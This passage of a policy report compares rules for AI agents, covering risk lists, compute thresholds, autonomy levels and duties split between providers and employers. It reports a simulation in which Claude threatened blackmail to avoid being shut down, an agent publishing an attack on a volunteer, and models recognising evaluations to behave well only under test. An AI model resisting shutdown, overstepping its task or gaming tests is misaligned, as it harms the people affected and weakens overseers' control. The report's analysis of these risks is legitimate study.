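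The complaint needs even closer control. IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible actions and those that may create legal liability, and it counts sending messages and making payments as irreversible. The agent could draft the reply, but the owner would approve it before it left the firm. Enforcing this through the agent's permissions is safer than relying on its instructions, which it may not follow. In another of IMDA's cases, a Hong Kong company called Terminal 3 sets a maximum payment before each payroll run, and the hardware blocks any action outside the agent's authority. The owner could set the limit for unapproved settlements at zero.

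With these checkpoints, the owner could catch the faulty settlement before the applicant received it, if they recognised the problem. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, since a reviewer who approves everything in seconds is probably not reading it. But a firm faces no penalty for ignoring the framework, and if it does, its agent will send the email. Other law may not help a rejected applicant much either. Singapore's Workplace Fairness Act, which will prohibit several kinds of discrimination in hiring, will at first exempt employers with fewer than 25 employees.

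If Singapore made the checkpoints compulsory, it would have to specify which actions need approval, and the result would resemble a list of actions instead of domains.

### Agents that obey the law

The four regimes all put duties on people and companies. A more radical proposal is to design the agent itself to follow legal rules. Faroldi (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, argues that a sufficiently general agent has no intended purpose specific enough for the EU's kind of risk assessment. People have no intended purpose either. The law gives them obligations, expects them to understand these, and holds them responsible for breaking them. Faroldi thinks general agents should be governed similarly.

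The argument rests on three similarities between people and general agents. Both can change their behaviour in response to reasons, both are too unpredictable to be controlled by physical restraints alone, and observers cannot reliably tell whether either has accepted a rule or is only complying with it. Faroldi would keep conventional risk assessment for agents in closed settings, such as a coding agent confined to its test environment.

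The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design advanced agents to refuse illegal actions even when these would benefit the person giving the orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates and examines this proposal. The reasoning comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. An employee whose boss orders a fraud still has a duty not to commit it, and this prevents the boss from profiting by having someone else break the law. If the boss replaces the employee with software that carries out any instruction, that protection disappears.

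In the bookkeeper task, this would answer the objection that principles work only after harm has occurred. If the owner told the agent to discard applicants over 50, the agent would refuse. Before settling the complaint, it would check the law and tell the owner that the applicant needed independent advice. It would act the same way in any domain.

Developers might not do this without a legal requirement. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted in a 1994 paper that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that society has not rejected them.

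Legislators wrote most laws for people, so the laws may not fit AI systems well. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that an action may be harmless when a person does it but harmful when AI systems do it at great speed or scale. For example, large numbers of agents could learn to get around rules against manipulating financial markets. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software. An agent could rank women lower for months without violating the Texas act, as long as nobody intended this.

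An agent that followed the law would also have to interpret its vague terms. It would have to decide whether a human's involvement was "meaningful" or an effect "significant", which employers and regulators already struggle to do. If it misread such a term, it could repeat the mistake at every firm that used it, whereas an employer's mistake affects its own applicants. Developers could have agents refer doubtful cases to a person, but an agent that did so constantly would be of little use.

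Faroldi's third similarity also works against the proposal. If observation cannot distinguish an agent that accepts the law from one that complies for the moment, a regulator cannot check which kind the developer has built. We have the same problem with people, but we can fine or imprison them, and an agent has no money or liberty to lose. Faroldi recognises that somebody else would have to pay, and recommends that the Commission study compulsory insurance, liability for developers when nobody else can pay, and compensation schemes for particular sectors. His immediate proposals are modest, beginning with an independent study of whether the AI Act's risk management rules can work for agents already on the market.

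Part of this idea can be tested now. One of Faroldi's measures for agents in closed settings adds up an agent's probabilities of breaking each rule in a set. A developer could run 1,000 simulated recruitments and count the violations. If the agent settled a discrimination claim without independent advice in 30 runs and rejected someone because of age in two, its score would be 0.032 violations per task. An authority could set a maximum score before release, which would be much easier to enforce than a duty to accept the law. But the score would cover only the rules and situations tested, and Faroldi doubts that anyone can estimate such probabilities for a truly general agent.

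## The case for triggers based on capability

A general agent has the same abilities in every domain, whether or not legislators have listed the task it is doing. Supporters of a capability-based trigger therefore think that duties should depend on what a model or agent can do, and that its developer should meet them before anyone decides what the product is for.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes two experiments by the AI company Anthropic that support this view. In 2025 the company let its model Claude run an office vending machine, a use that appears on no risk list. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, offered to deliver goods in person in a blue blazer and red tie, and tried to contact the security team when staff told it that it was a computer program. In a separate simulation, Claude had a broad goal and access to a company's email, where it found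 plans to shut it down. It threatened to reveal personal information from the emails unless the shutdown was called off. Anthropic designed that scenario to leave Claude few other ways to reach its goal, so the result is weak evidence of how often agents would do this at work. But an agent needs only access to embarrassing emails to attempt blackmail, and it could do so while buying office supplies as easily as while hiring.

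Legislators have applied capability triggers to models, mostly based on training compute. Researchers have proposed extending these triggers to agents by grading how independently an agent works and how much it can change its environment.

### Systemic risk at 10^25 operations

The EU AI Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose models. Providers generally have to document their model and have a copyright policy. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. This second level covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and the provider must then notify the Commission. Enforcement of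 the model rules starts on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

A model below the threshold can still qualify. The Commission can designate it on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, training data, compute, input and output types, benchmark results and number of users. The benchmark criterion also covers the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says autonomy or tool use can be "decisive" for designation, though it calls the Commission's thinking on agents preliminary.

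The tool criterion is awkward because a model gets its tools from the software around it. In the bookkeeper example, another company wrote that software. The sensible reading is that the Commission should consider how well a model uses tools once somebody connects them. Otherwise a developer could acquire duties because of what its customers built.

### Agents in the code of practice

Providers of systemic-risk models can show compliance by following the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Those that follow it must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks that their models' abilities could create.

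The Act does not mention agents, but the code covers them in some detail. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, providers have to test a model in ways that bring out its full abilities, including with tools attached. Testing it only on single questions is not enough if it will pursue a goal over many steps. Providers also have to consider whether the model keeps learning after release and whether it might collude with other AI systems. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, they must restrict the model or withhold it.

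The main practical advantage of regulating models is that a developer can test once for dangerous abilities that every agent built on the model would share. Otherwise, thousands of software companies would have to repeat the work, mostly with less expertise.

### Thresholds in the United States and South Korea

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, set a pattern that New York and Illinois have followed. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and apply their heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. South Korea uses the same compute figure but adds two conditions.

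| Law | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Time to report an incident | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | None, and the Commission can designate smaller models | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Enforceable |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
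| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Starts on 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | State-of-the-art technology and potentially wide, serious effects | 24 hours | In force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before fines |

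California's *SB 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new model, giving its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using their models internally. The bill leaves the content of these disclosures largely to the companies and, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, sets no particular standards for them.

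The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, copies most of this. It also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a statement of who owns the company. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In Illinois, large developers will also need an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York dropped similar requirements before their bills became law.

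Congress could still override the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 House draft by a Republican and a Democrat.

In South Korea, the developer of a covered model must manage risks throughout the model's life and set up a team to respond to incidents. According to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a company further down the chain can also become responsible if it substantially modifies the system. One example in the government's guidelines is a change to the deployment environment that expands the system's use. A software company that gives a model a mailbox and an electronic signature has arguably made such a change. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000.

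Few models meet these tests. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, uses estimates by the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026 these put three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about 15 between 10^25 and 10^26. The real numbers are probably higher, because companies rarely publish their training compute and Epoch can't estimate every model. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that in January the Korean government believed no model anywhere met its criteria. Epoch had already put some models above Korea's compute threshold, so the other two conditions may be what excludes them.

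### Catastrophic risk and the bookkeeper

The American laws target catastrophes. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The crimes include extortion, so the blackmail in Anthropic's simulation is the kind of conduct the laws cover, but threatening one manager falls far below the required scale. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts this focus with that of most state AI laws, which concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception.

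If the firm's agent runs on a frontier model, the model's developer has duties in all three states once the laws apply, even if nobody ever uses the model for hiring. The software company and the firm have none, because neither trained the model. These laws don't require anyone to check whether the agent ranks women lower than men. The developer's report on the model is the most useful thing the owner could get, because it might restrict the model's use for employment decisions, but the developer doesn't have to mention employment.

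EU law comes a little closer. Its definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and the code of practice gives providers 15 days to report such harm. If a developer learned that its model had caused serious discrimination in hiring, it might have to tell the AI Office. But a rejected applicant doesn't know which model the agent runs on, and so doesn't know which developer to tell.

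The code's open-ended search for other systemic risks may not cover unfair ranking before release. One of the Act's recitals mentions harmful bias and discrimination, but a systemic risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, and much weaker software can discriminate too.

### Grading agents

Proposals to regulate agents by capability go back at least to early 2024, when Cohen and colleagues published *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* in *Science*. The paper is about "long-term planning agents", which choose plans by how well those plans serve a goal over a long period. It argues that no test could show that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind is safe, because the agent might recognise the test and behave well until it was over. It therefore calls on governments to stop developers from building such agents, and to use the resources needed to train an agent to estimate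 whether it would be dangerous.

Later research supports part of this argument. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2025 paper which found that language models often detect when they are being evaluated. Legislators have nevertheless chosen disclosure and testing over a ban. The proposal would not have covered the bookkeeper agent, because Cohen and colleagues had in mind systems that might outplan the people trying to control them, and a few weeks of recruitment by an office agent falls far short of that.

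More recent proposals grade ordinary agents too. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use four scales. Autonomy is how far an agent can act without a person, efficacy is how much it can change its surroundings, goal complexity is how elaborate a goal it can pursue, and generality is how many kinds of task it can do. Each agent gets a profile instead of a single score. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can plan extremely well but has almost no generality. An early chatbot could discuss nearly anything but had very little efficacy.

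In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) set out one five-level scale based on what the user still does. They suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate in a given setting.

| Level | User's role | The owner's part in hiring a bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Does the hiring and asks the agent for help, such as a draft advert |
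| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work, for example by reading half the applications |
| 3 | Consultant | Answers the agent's questions about what the firm needs |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs permission |
| 5 | Observer | Can watch the agent and stop it |

The bookkeeper agent is at level 5 because the owner typed one instruction and no step waits for a reply. If the owner then withdraws its permission to make payments, the agent must ask before paying for the advert, the credit report, the €2,000 advance or the settlement, so it drops to level 4.

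The agent still ranks all 140 applicants and rejects most without anyone reading their files. The firm's money isn't much safer, since the agent keeps the electronic signature and can still commit the firm to a salary of up to €60,000 a year. If the owner restored the payment permission but insisted on approving every rejection, the agent would also be at level 4. A law that reserved strict duties for level 5 would treat both arrangements the same, although only the second protects applicants.

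Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile gives more information. Withdrawing the payment permission mainly lowers the agent's efficacy. Its generality and goal complexity stay the same because it can still attempt the same range of work. But a legislator would have to combine the profile's four scores into one legal test, and the bookkeeper example doesn't suggest an obvious way to do that.

Feng and colleagues also stress that autonomy is a design choice that can vary independently of ability, so a level 1 tool can use an excellent model and a mediocre model can run a shop. Andon Labs' agent Luna worked at or near level 5 when it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers. A trigger based on autonomy alone would rightly cover Luna, but one based on ability alone might miss it. Singapore's voluntary framework already recommends that firms consider how independently an agent works. The listed-use laws in the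 EU, Colorado, California and South Korea don't tie duties to levels of autonomy.

### Unfair ranking by weaker software

The biggest weakness of capability triggers, at least for this task, is that systems with very little capability can cause some of the worst harms. Amazon started building a recruitment tool in 2014, well before today's large language models. The tool learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men, and marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had abandoned it.

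Language models far below the legal thresholds show similar problems. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) took real CVs, changed only the names, and had three models match them to job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests and names associated with women in only 11%. All three were built on a model with about seven billion parameters, small by current standards. The experiment measured matching scores, not real hiring decisions, so it can't show how many people lost jobs, but it does show that a compute threshold would miss the problem.

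Raising or lowering the threshold would not help. A threshold low enough to include these models would also include a huge number of harmless ones, and the developers would still test for weapons and cyberattacks, which have nothing to do with CVs.

Capability triggers also depend on abilities carrying over from one setting to another, which agents' abilities do not always do. Gardhouse and colleagues use the word "jaggedness" for performance that varies sharply from task to task. Anthropic's vending agent did much better in the company's own offices after it got better models and a second agent as its "CEO". The same system then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A single test of general ability would not have predicted both results. This inconsistency matters a lot for ordinary work, where an agent has to do the job properly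 every time. It matters less for the dangers in the code of practice, because a developer only needs to find out whether a model can help build a weapon at all.

### Compute after pretraining

Training compute was a fairly good proxy for ability when developers used nearly all of it for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers now use much more in later stages, especially reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces what worked. They also use more compute when the model runs, by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts at a problem.

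California and New York count later training toward their thresholds. If a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 puts the model above the threshold, although neither stage would alone. The EU figure is also cumulative. None of these laws counts the compute that a model uses while it works. An agent that drafts ten replies to a complaint and sends the best may do better than an agent that uses the same model and writes only one, but both have the same training total.

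Smaller models can also catch up by learning from the outputs of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. Legislators removed this provision, and CSIS suggests they probably saw that other techniques could produce small but powerful models that it would not cover. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as large ones. The text of SB 53 states that models from smaller companies may later pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be needed.

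The EU is better prepared, since the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold without new legislation. Compute can therefore serve as an easy first check that a later assessment can correct. The threshold will keep getting less useful, though, and designation only works if officials learn about a capable model in time.

### Model rules alongside use rules

Few supporters claim that rules on models can replace rules on use. Staes-Polet (2025), in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, explains that the Act's chapters on models and on high-risk systems can both apply to a single agent. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest how to divide problems between the two kinds of rules. Some problems, such as a tendency to reproduce sensitive training data, are easier to fix in the model, because otherwise every company that builds on it has to add its own safeguards. Other problems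 appear only when someone connects the model to particular tools and uses it in a particular setting, and the developer can't foresee all of those.

In the bookkeeper task, the developer would check whether the model could carry out cyberattacks or resist being shut down, and the software company would test the ranking for bias if hiring was part of the agent's intended purpose. This division of duties is a good answer to the Amazon example, because nobody would expect the model rules to deal with that example.

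The case is less convincing for the agent's last step. If the agent settles a rejected applicant's complaint on bad terms, no risk list clearly covers the settlement, and the harm is far too small for the catastrophic-risk laws. Combining the two sets of rules still leaves a gap where only general law, such as Britain's Equality Act, applies.

### Regulating companies in place of models

Some critics of compute thresholds would keep the focus on the most advanced AI but stop classifying models one by one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the developer instead, based on a trigger such as its total spending on AI research and development. Regulators would not need to work out how much compute went into each model or whether a distilled version counts separately. The rules could also cover what a company does with a model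 before release, when outsiders can't see it.

The American state laws already focus partly on the company, through their $500 million revenue test and several of their duties, such as California's protection for employees who report dangers and the summaries of risk from internal use. But revenue is a poor measure of what a company can build. A well-funded laboratory with no products could train a frontier model and avoid the heavier duties, so research spending would probably be a better test. Neither test would cover a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

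For the bookkeeper task, a company-based trigger has the same limits as a threshold on models. It would apply to the handful of companies that train the most advanced models, but not to the business that sells the office agent, which might have 50 employees, or the firm that uses it, which has 12. Even if the law required the model's developer to have excellent safety procedures, the agent could still reject 135 applicants without anyone checking why.

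## Can an agent's risk class be fixed before use?

Risk lists and compute thresholds classify AI before release, while Colorado's law and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation apply only when a decision is made about a person. This difference matters more for a general agent than for a CV scanner, because much of what a general agent does depends on the customer.

Supporters of early classification need to show that the relevant facts exist before release, and that the class will still be right once the agent has new tools or a new model. Supporters of judging each use need to show that somebody will notice when the agent starts on a serious decision, in time to protect the person affected. An employer can notify applicants on the day it uses the agent, but can't test the ranking for bias while 140 people wait for an answer.

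### Faroldi's three premises

Faroldi thinks early risk assessment fails in principle for general agents. He says it assumes that the product has a stable purpose, that people can misuse it in a limited number of foreseeable ways, and that someone can estimate how likely and how severe its harms are. He argues that a sufficiently general agent meets none of these assumptions. Better data or more careful testing would not help, because the problem is the generality that customers are paying for.

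Whether Annex III covers an agent depends mainly on its purpose, so much of Faroldi's argument concerns what happens after classification. If he is right about purpose, the agent's risk class is in doubt. If he is right only about misuse and the odds of harm, regulators can still classify an agent before release, but the safety work that follows will be unreliable.

Faroldi argues that "helping users" is too vague a purpose to identify any risks, while anything more specific misdescribes a product whose value is that it does whatever the user needs. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission leaves the provider to resolve this dilemma by describing and limiting the agent's uses. Gardhouse and colleagues, who criticise much of the Act, say that this brings "much-needed clarity".

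The Commission has the stronger argument on the label. Annex III contains about 25 uses, and a provider can state for each whether it offers the agent for that use, without describing everything the agent might do. Many sellers also name their markets already. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, all capable of general tasks with little set-up. The companies behind 11 of them advertise automation of business functions such as HR, sales, customer support and IT. Some of the 11 may not mention HR, and HR is wider than recruitment. Still, a company that advertises its agent for HR work can foresee that customers may hire with it.

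Faroldi is more convincing on misuse. The maker of a coffee machine can list the few ways to misuse it, but an agent can combine actions in sequences that no developer anticipated. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, describe a February 2026 case in which an agent using OpenClaw wrote and published an article attacking a volunteer who had turned down its contribution to a software project. Few providers would have listed this as a foreseeable misuse.

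A provider can limit what an agent does without foreseeing why it might do it. An agent that needs approval to publish anything cannot publish an attack by itself, whatever steps led up to it. The provider knows before release which tools it supplies, even though the agent could use them in endless sequences. This is only a partial answer, because a single tool, such as a web browser, can give the agent access to most of the internet.

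The premise about harm has a similar weakness. Faroldi points out that an agent can change the odds and severity of harm by its own actions, such as sending an email or starting a transaction. Gardhouse and Oueslati add that the Act requires accuracy to be measured for high-risk systems, but many agent tasks have no correct answer to measure it against. Their example is an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention. Job applicants have no single correct ranking either. Even so, a provider that knows its agent will be used to rank them can test it before release by swapping the names on a set of CVs, the method Wilson and Caliskan used. The provider can then measure one serious harm without deciding who the best candidate is.

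Faroldi calls the three failures conceptual, but he proposes a study to check whether they occur in real agents, which would be unnecessary if they followed from the concept of an agent. The study makes more sense as a way of learning which marketed agents are general enough for the argument to apply. He accepts that assessors can measure risk for agents in closed settings, for example by how far an agent's behaviour falls short of an ideal agent's in the same setting. An office agent with known tools and a named use in recruitment falls between closed-setting agents and fully general ones, and a provider could assess much of its risk before release.

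### Sensitive uses in AI companies' own terms

OpenAI and Google have both named sensitive areas in which they restrict the use of their general AI products. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including employment, education, housing, credit, insurance, migration and law enforcement. Google's December 2024 policy prohibited automated decisions that materially harm people's rights without human supervision in high-risk domains, such as employment, health care, finance, law, housing, insurance and social welfare.

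Anthropic's September 2025 policy set two conditions for uses in law, health care, insurance, finance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, and journalism. A qualified professional had to review the output before it became final, and the customer had to disclose the use of AI. These conditions applied only to consumer-facing uses, so it is unclear whether they covered an employer's private ranking of applicants.

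All three lists overlap heavily with Annex III and with Colorado's domains, which suggests that the sensitive uses of a general agent are at least partly foreseeable. Its exact steps may be unpredictable, but the areas of life in which it can do serious harm are mostly familiar.

The companies, however, used their lists differently from the EU. Their conditions apply when a customer uses the model for decisions in listed domains, so using the same model to draft a packing list triggers none of them. The companies leave the customer to notice when the conditions apply, which suits them commercially because it spares them that work. Under the Commission's draft, such terms would not keep a general agent out of the high-risk category.

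### What people use agents for

If agents rarely do anything serious, a strict risk class for the whole agent mostly covers harmless work. The best public data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which studied 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running code or sending a message) that other companies' software made through Anthropic's API. Nearly half were for software engineering, while business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent.

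About 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. The 73% figure is an upper bound, because Anthropic used its model Claude to classify the actions and Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

In the study, Claude scored the risk of each action from 1 to 10, and Anthropic published average scores for groups of similar actions but no percentage for risky actions. Sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7 and retrieving patients' medical records 4.4. Hiding code that steals access keys averaged 6.0, the highest score in the study's examples, though Anthropic believes many of these actions were security tests. Anthropic describes the vast majority of actions as low-risk, but the study's scale does not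 correspond to any legal category, so nobody can compare the result with the Commission's estimate of how many AI systems would be high-risk.

Agents can also look safer when risk is measured per action rather than per task. If an agent typically takes 125 actions per task and 0.8% of them are irreversible, it averages one irreversible action per task. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample overrepresents work with long chains of actions, such as coding. The study gives no figure for hiring, and it left out groups of actions that came from very few customers.

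Newer data do not fill this gap. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It found that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. This indicates heavy reliance on one agent but provides little information about recruitment or lending. The evidence suggests only that, in early 2026, most actions by agents built on one company's models were probably outside the areas that risk lists single out. That share may have changed since, as agents have spread beyond programming.

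### When a changed agent becomes a new system

An early classification also has to stay accurate once the agent is in use. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the Act for regulating separate models and systems ("artefacts") whose risks the provider is supposed to identify at release. An agent's risks depend on its tools, permissions and surroundings, which can all change while its stated purpose stays the same. If a customer connects an office agent to the payroll system, the agent can do more damage, but this doesn't necessarily give anyone new duties.

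Anthropic's data on Claude Code suggest that users can give an agent more freedom and supervise it differently without any new model release. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of independent work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models cannot be the only explanation. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users.

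EU law has a rule for changed systems, which Ferrario (2026) examines in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act*. A "substantial modification" is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The system then counts as new and needs a fresh assessment.

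Ferrario illustrates the difficulty with a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak, the provider retrains it every night for a month, and the hospital's engineers alter it too. The provider insists it is still the same system because its accuracy is stable, while many clinicians consider it a different one. The provider has sold licences to 12 institutions, so the answer affects more than this hospital.

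The exception for planned changes could address part of the criticism by Gardhouse and colleagues. The provider of a high-risk office agent could assess it with a mailbox, a browser and an electronic signature, and document that customers may switch each of them on or off. If a customer connected something else, such as the payroll, the assessment would not cover it, and the provider would have to check the agent again. The exception does not help with an agent that has never been high-risk, because adding a tool to such an agent matters only if its purpose changes too.

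A second problem is deciding whether two systems in use at the same time count as the same system. Ferrario finds no test for this in the Act for systems that are high-risk under Annex III. Suppose 300 firms use the office agent with different tools and instructions, and an authority finds that it rejects older applicants at one of them. The authority has to decide whether the provider must correct the agent for the other 299.

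Ferrario would treat two systems as identical if they have the same function and the same requirements for working properly, and meet those requirements equally well. This test might work for two border-control systems, but it is too strict for an agent whose performance varies from customer to customer, because almost no two copies would count as identical. An authority would do better to ask whether the other firms use the component that caused the fault, such as the model or the ranking instructions.

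### Ten thousand tasks, 200 of them hiring

An invented example shows how much each approach covers. A software company's agent completes 10,000 tasks for customers in a year. Of these, 200 are recruitments like the bookkeeper's, each with 140 applicants and a shortlist of five. The other 9,800, such as ordering supplies and filing invoices, are not on any risk list.

If the company offers the agent for any office work, the EU's high-risk label covers all 10,000 tasks, though 98% of them are unrelated to any listed use. Compliance costs do not grow in proportion, because the company tests the ranking and writes the documentation once, though record-keeping may continue through every task. If the company properly excludes hiring, it has no high-risk duties for any of the tasks, even the 200 recruitments, and the customers who used the agent to hire may have become providers under Article 25.

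Colorado's approach covers only the 200 recruitments, but these affect 28,000 applicants, so the number of decisions is large even though the share of tasks is small. Somebody has to identify those recruitments, however. Suppose the software company builds a detector that recognises 95% of hiring tasks and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It finds 190 recruitments and also flags 196 other tasks, so slightly more than half of its alerts are wrong. A false alert does little harm if the agent only asks the customer whether the task involves hiring somebody. The ten recruitments it misses involve 1,400 applicants, who may never learn that software assessed them.

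Bias is much easier to find across many employers than within one. Suppose the agent handles 200 recruitments, each with 70 men and 70 women, and shortlists three men and two women every time. No single employer would notice, because five places can't be split evenly. But the agent would have shortlisted 600 men and 400 women in total, whereas chance alone would usually keep the split within about 530 to 470. This would not prove discrimination, since the men might have been better qualified, but it would be a good reason to investigate.

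| Information | Who holds it | When it becomes available |
|---|---|---|
| The uses for which the company offers the agent, and the tools it supplies | Software company | Before release |
| Weaknesses of the model in general | Model developer | Before release, if it tests for them |
| The tools and permissions a customer has switched on | Employer, and the software company if it hosts the agent | At set-up |
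| That a particular task is a recruitment | Employer | When the owner types the instruction, or later if the agent decides to hire |
| The pattern of results across many employers | Software company, if contracts and privacy law let it combine them | After months of use |
| Whether a person reviewed a rejection | Employer | At the decision |

The model developer is usually in the worst position to judge how a model is being used. Anthropic, for example, has no reliable way to link separate requests from its business customers into one session. It might process a CV and later a rejection email without knowing that both belong to the same recruitment.

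Staufer and colleagues found that who knows what about an agent varies by product. OpenAI controls both the model behind its ChatGPT Agent and the software around it, and can see how people use the agent. HubSpot, a business software company, sells a platform where customers configure their own agents, which run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't anticipate every setting in which customers will use these agents, and the customers can't inspect the model. Customers often have little published information to rely on either. Staufer and colleagues found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and only four had safety documentation for the agent itself rather than its model.

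### Duties before release and duties at the decision

The provider should do the work that has to happen before use or that requires results from many customers, since an employer with 12 staff can't test a model for bias. For recruitment, that means testing the ranking, limiting the tools, building in record-keeping, and watching for patterns like the 600 to 400 split. The employer should give notice, arrange a human review and explain the result, because it knows who applied and what happened to them, and the provider can't reconsider a rejection at a firm it has never dealt with.

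This division works if the provider offers the agent for hiring. If the provider has excluded hiring, an early classification is much less useful for the 200 recruitments, because the agent will be labelled "not high-risk" while it ranks 28,000 people. Some duty has to arise at the moment of use. The employer is the natural party to bear it, but the provider could make it far easier to meet by having the agent ask, before it starts a task that looks like recruitment, whether it is. If the customer said yes, the agent could refuse or hand over the information the customer needs to comply. The Commission's draft does not require this.

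Anthropic warns legislators against requiring people to approve every action an agent takes, because experienced users tend to monitor the agent and step in when something goes wrong. The company has a commercial interest in light rules, and its evidence comes mostly from programming, where a user can run the code and see whether it works. An employer has no similar way to tell when an agent has rejected a good applicant. In hiring, a duty to review decisions about people is therefore easier to justify than a duty to approve each email or file access.

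Dividing duties between provider and deployer still leaves out some companies. Other firms often build and maintain the tools an agent uses, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that these firms may be neither model providers nor system providers under the Act. If a tool that reads CVs drops the last page of every file, the applicants suffer, but the toolmaker's duties depend largely on its contract with the provider.

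## Are the triggers applied consistently, and can they be avoided?

Dividing duties between the provider and the employer works only if both can tell when a duty applies and neither can easily avoid it. Defenders of risk lists say the main advantage of lists is certainty. Critics answer that lists are unclear in borderline cases and easy to avoid.

The same two measures apply to principles and capability triggers. One is agreement, whether different people who classify the same system reach the same result. The other is avoidance, whether a company changes the legal result without much changing what its software does to people. The studies below looked at narrower software or at banks, not general agents, so they are only indirect evidence about an agent like the one that hires the bookkeeper.

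### Agreement about the EU list

The appliedAI initiative could not classify 40% of the 106 systems in its 2023 study. The unclassified systems were spread unevenly across hiring, finance and law, the three areas that the bookkeeper task crosses.

| Company function | High-risk | Unclear | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Accounting and finance | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Legal | 1 | 5 | 4 |

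The list was clear for hiring and much less clear for finance and law. It was unclear, for example, whether a company that must look for money laundering does so on behalf of the police. The European Commission has since said in draft guidelines that it does not, so guidance can make a list clearer over time.

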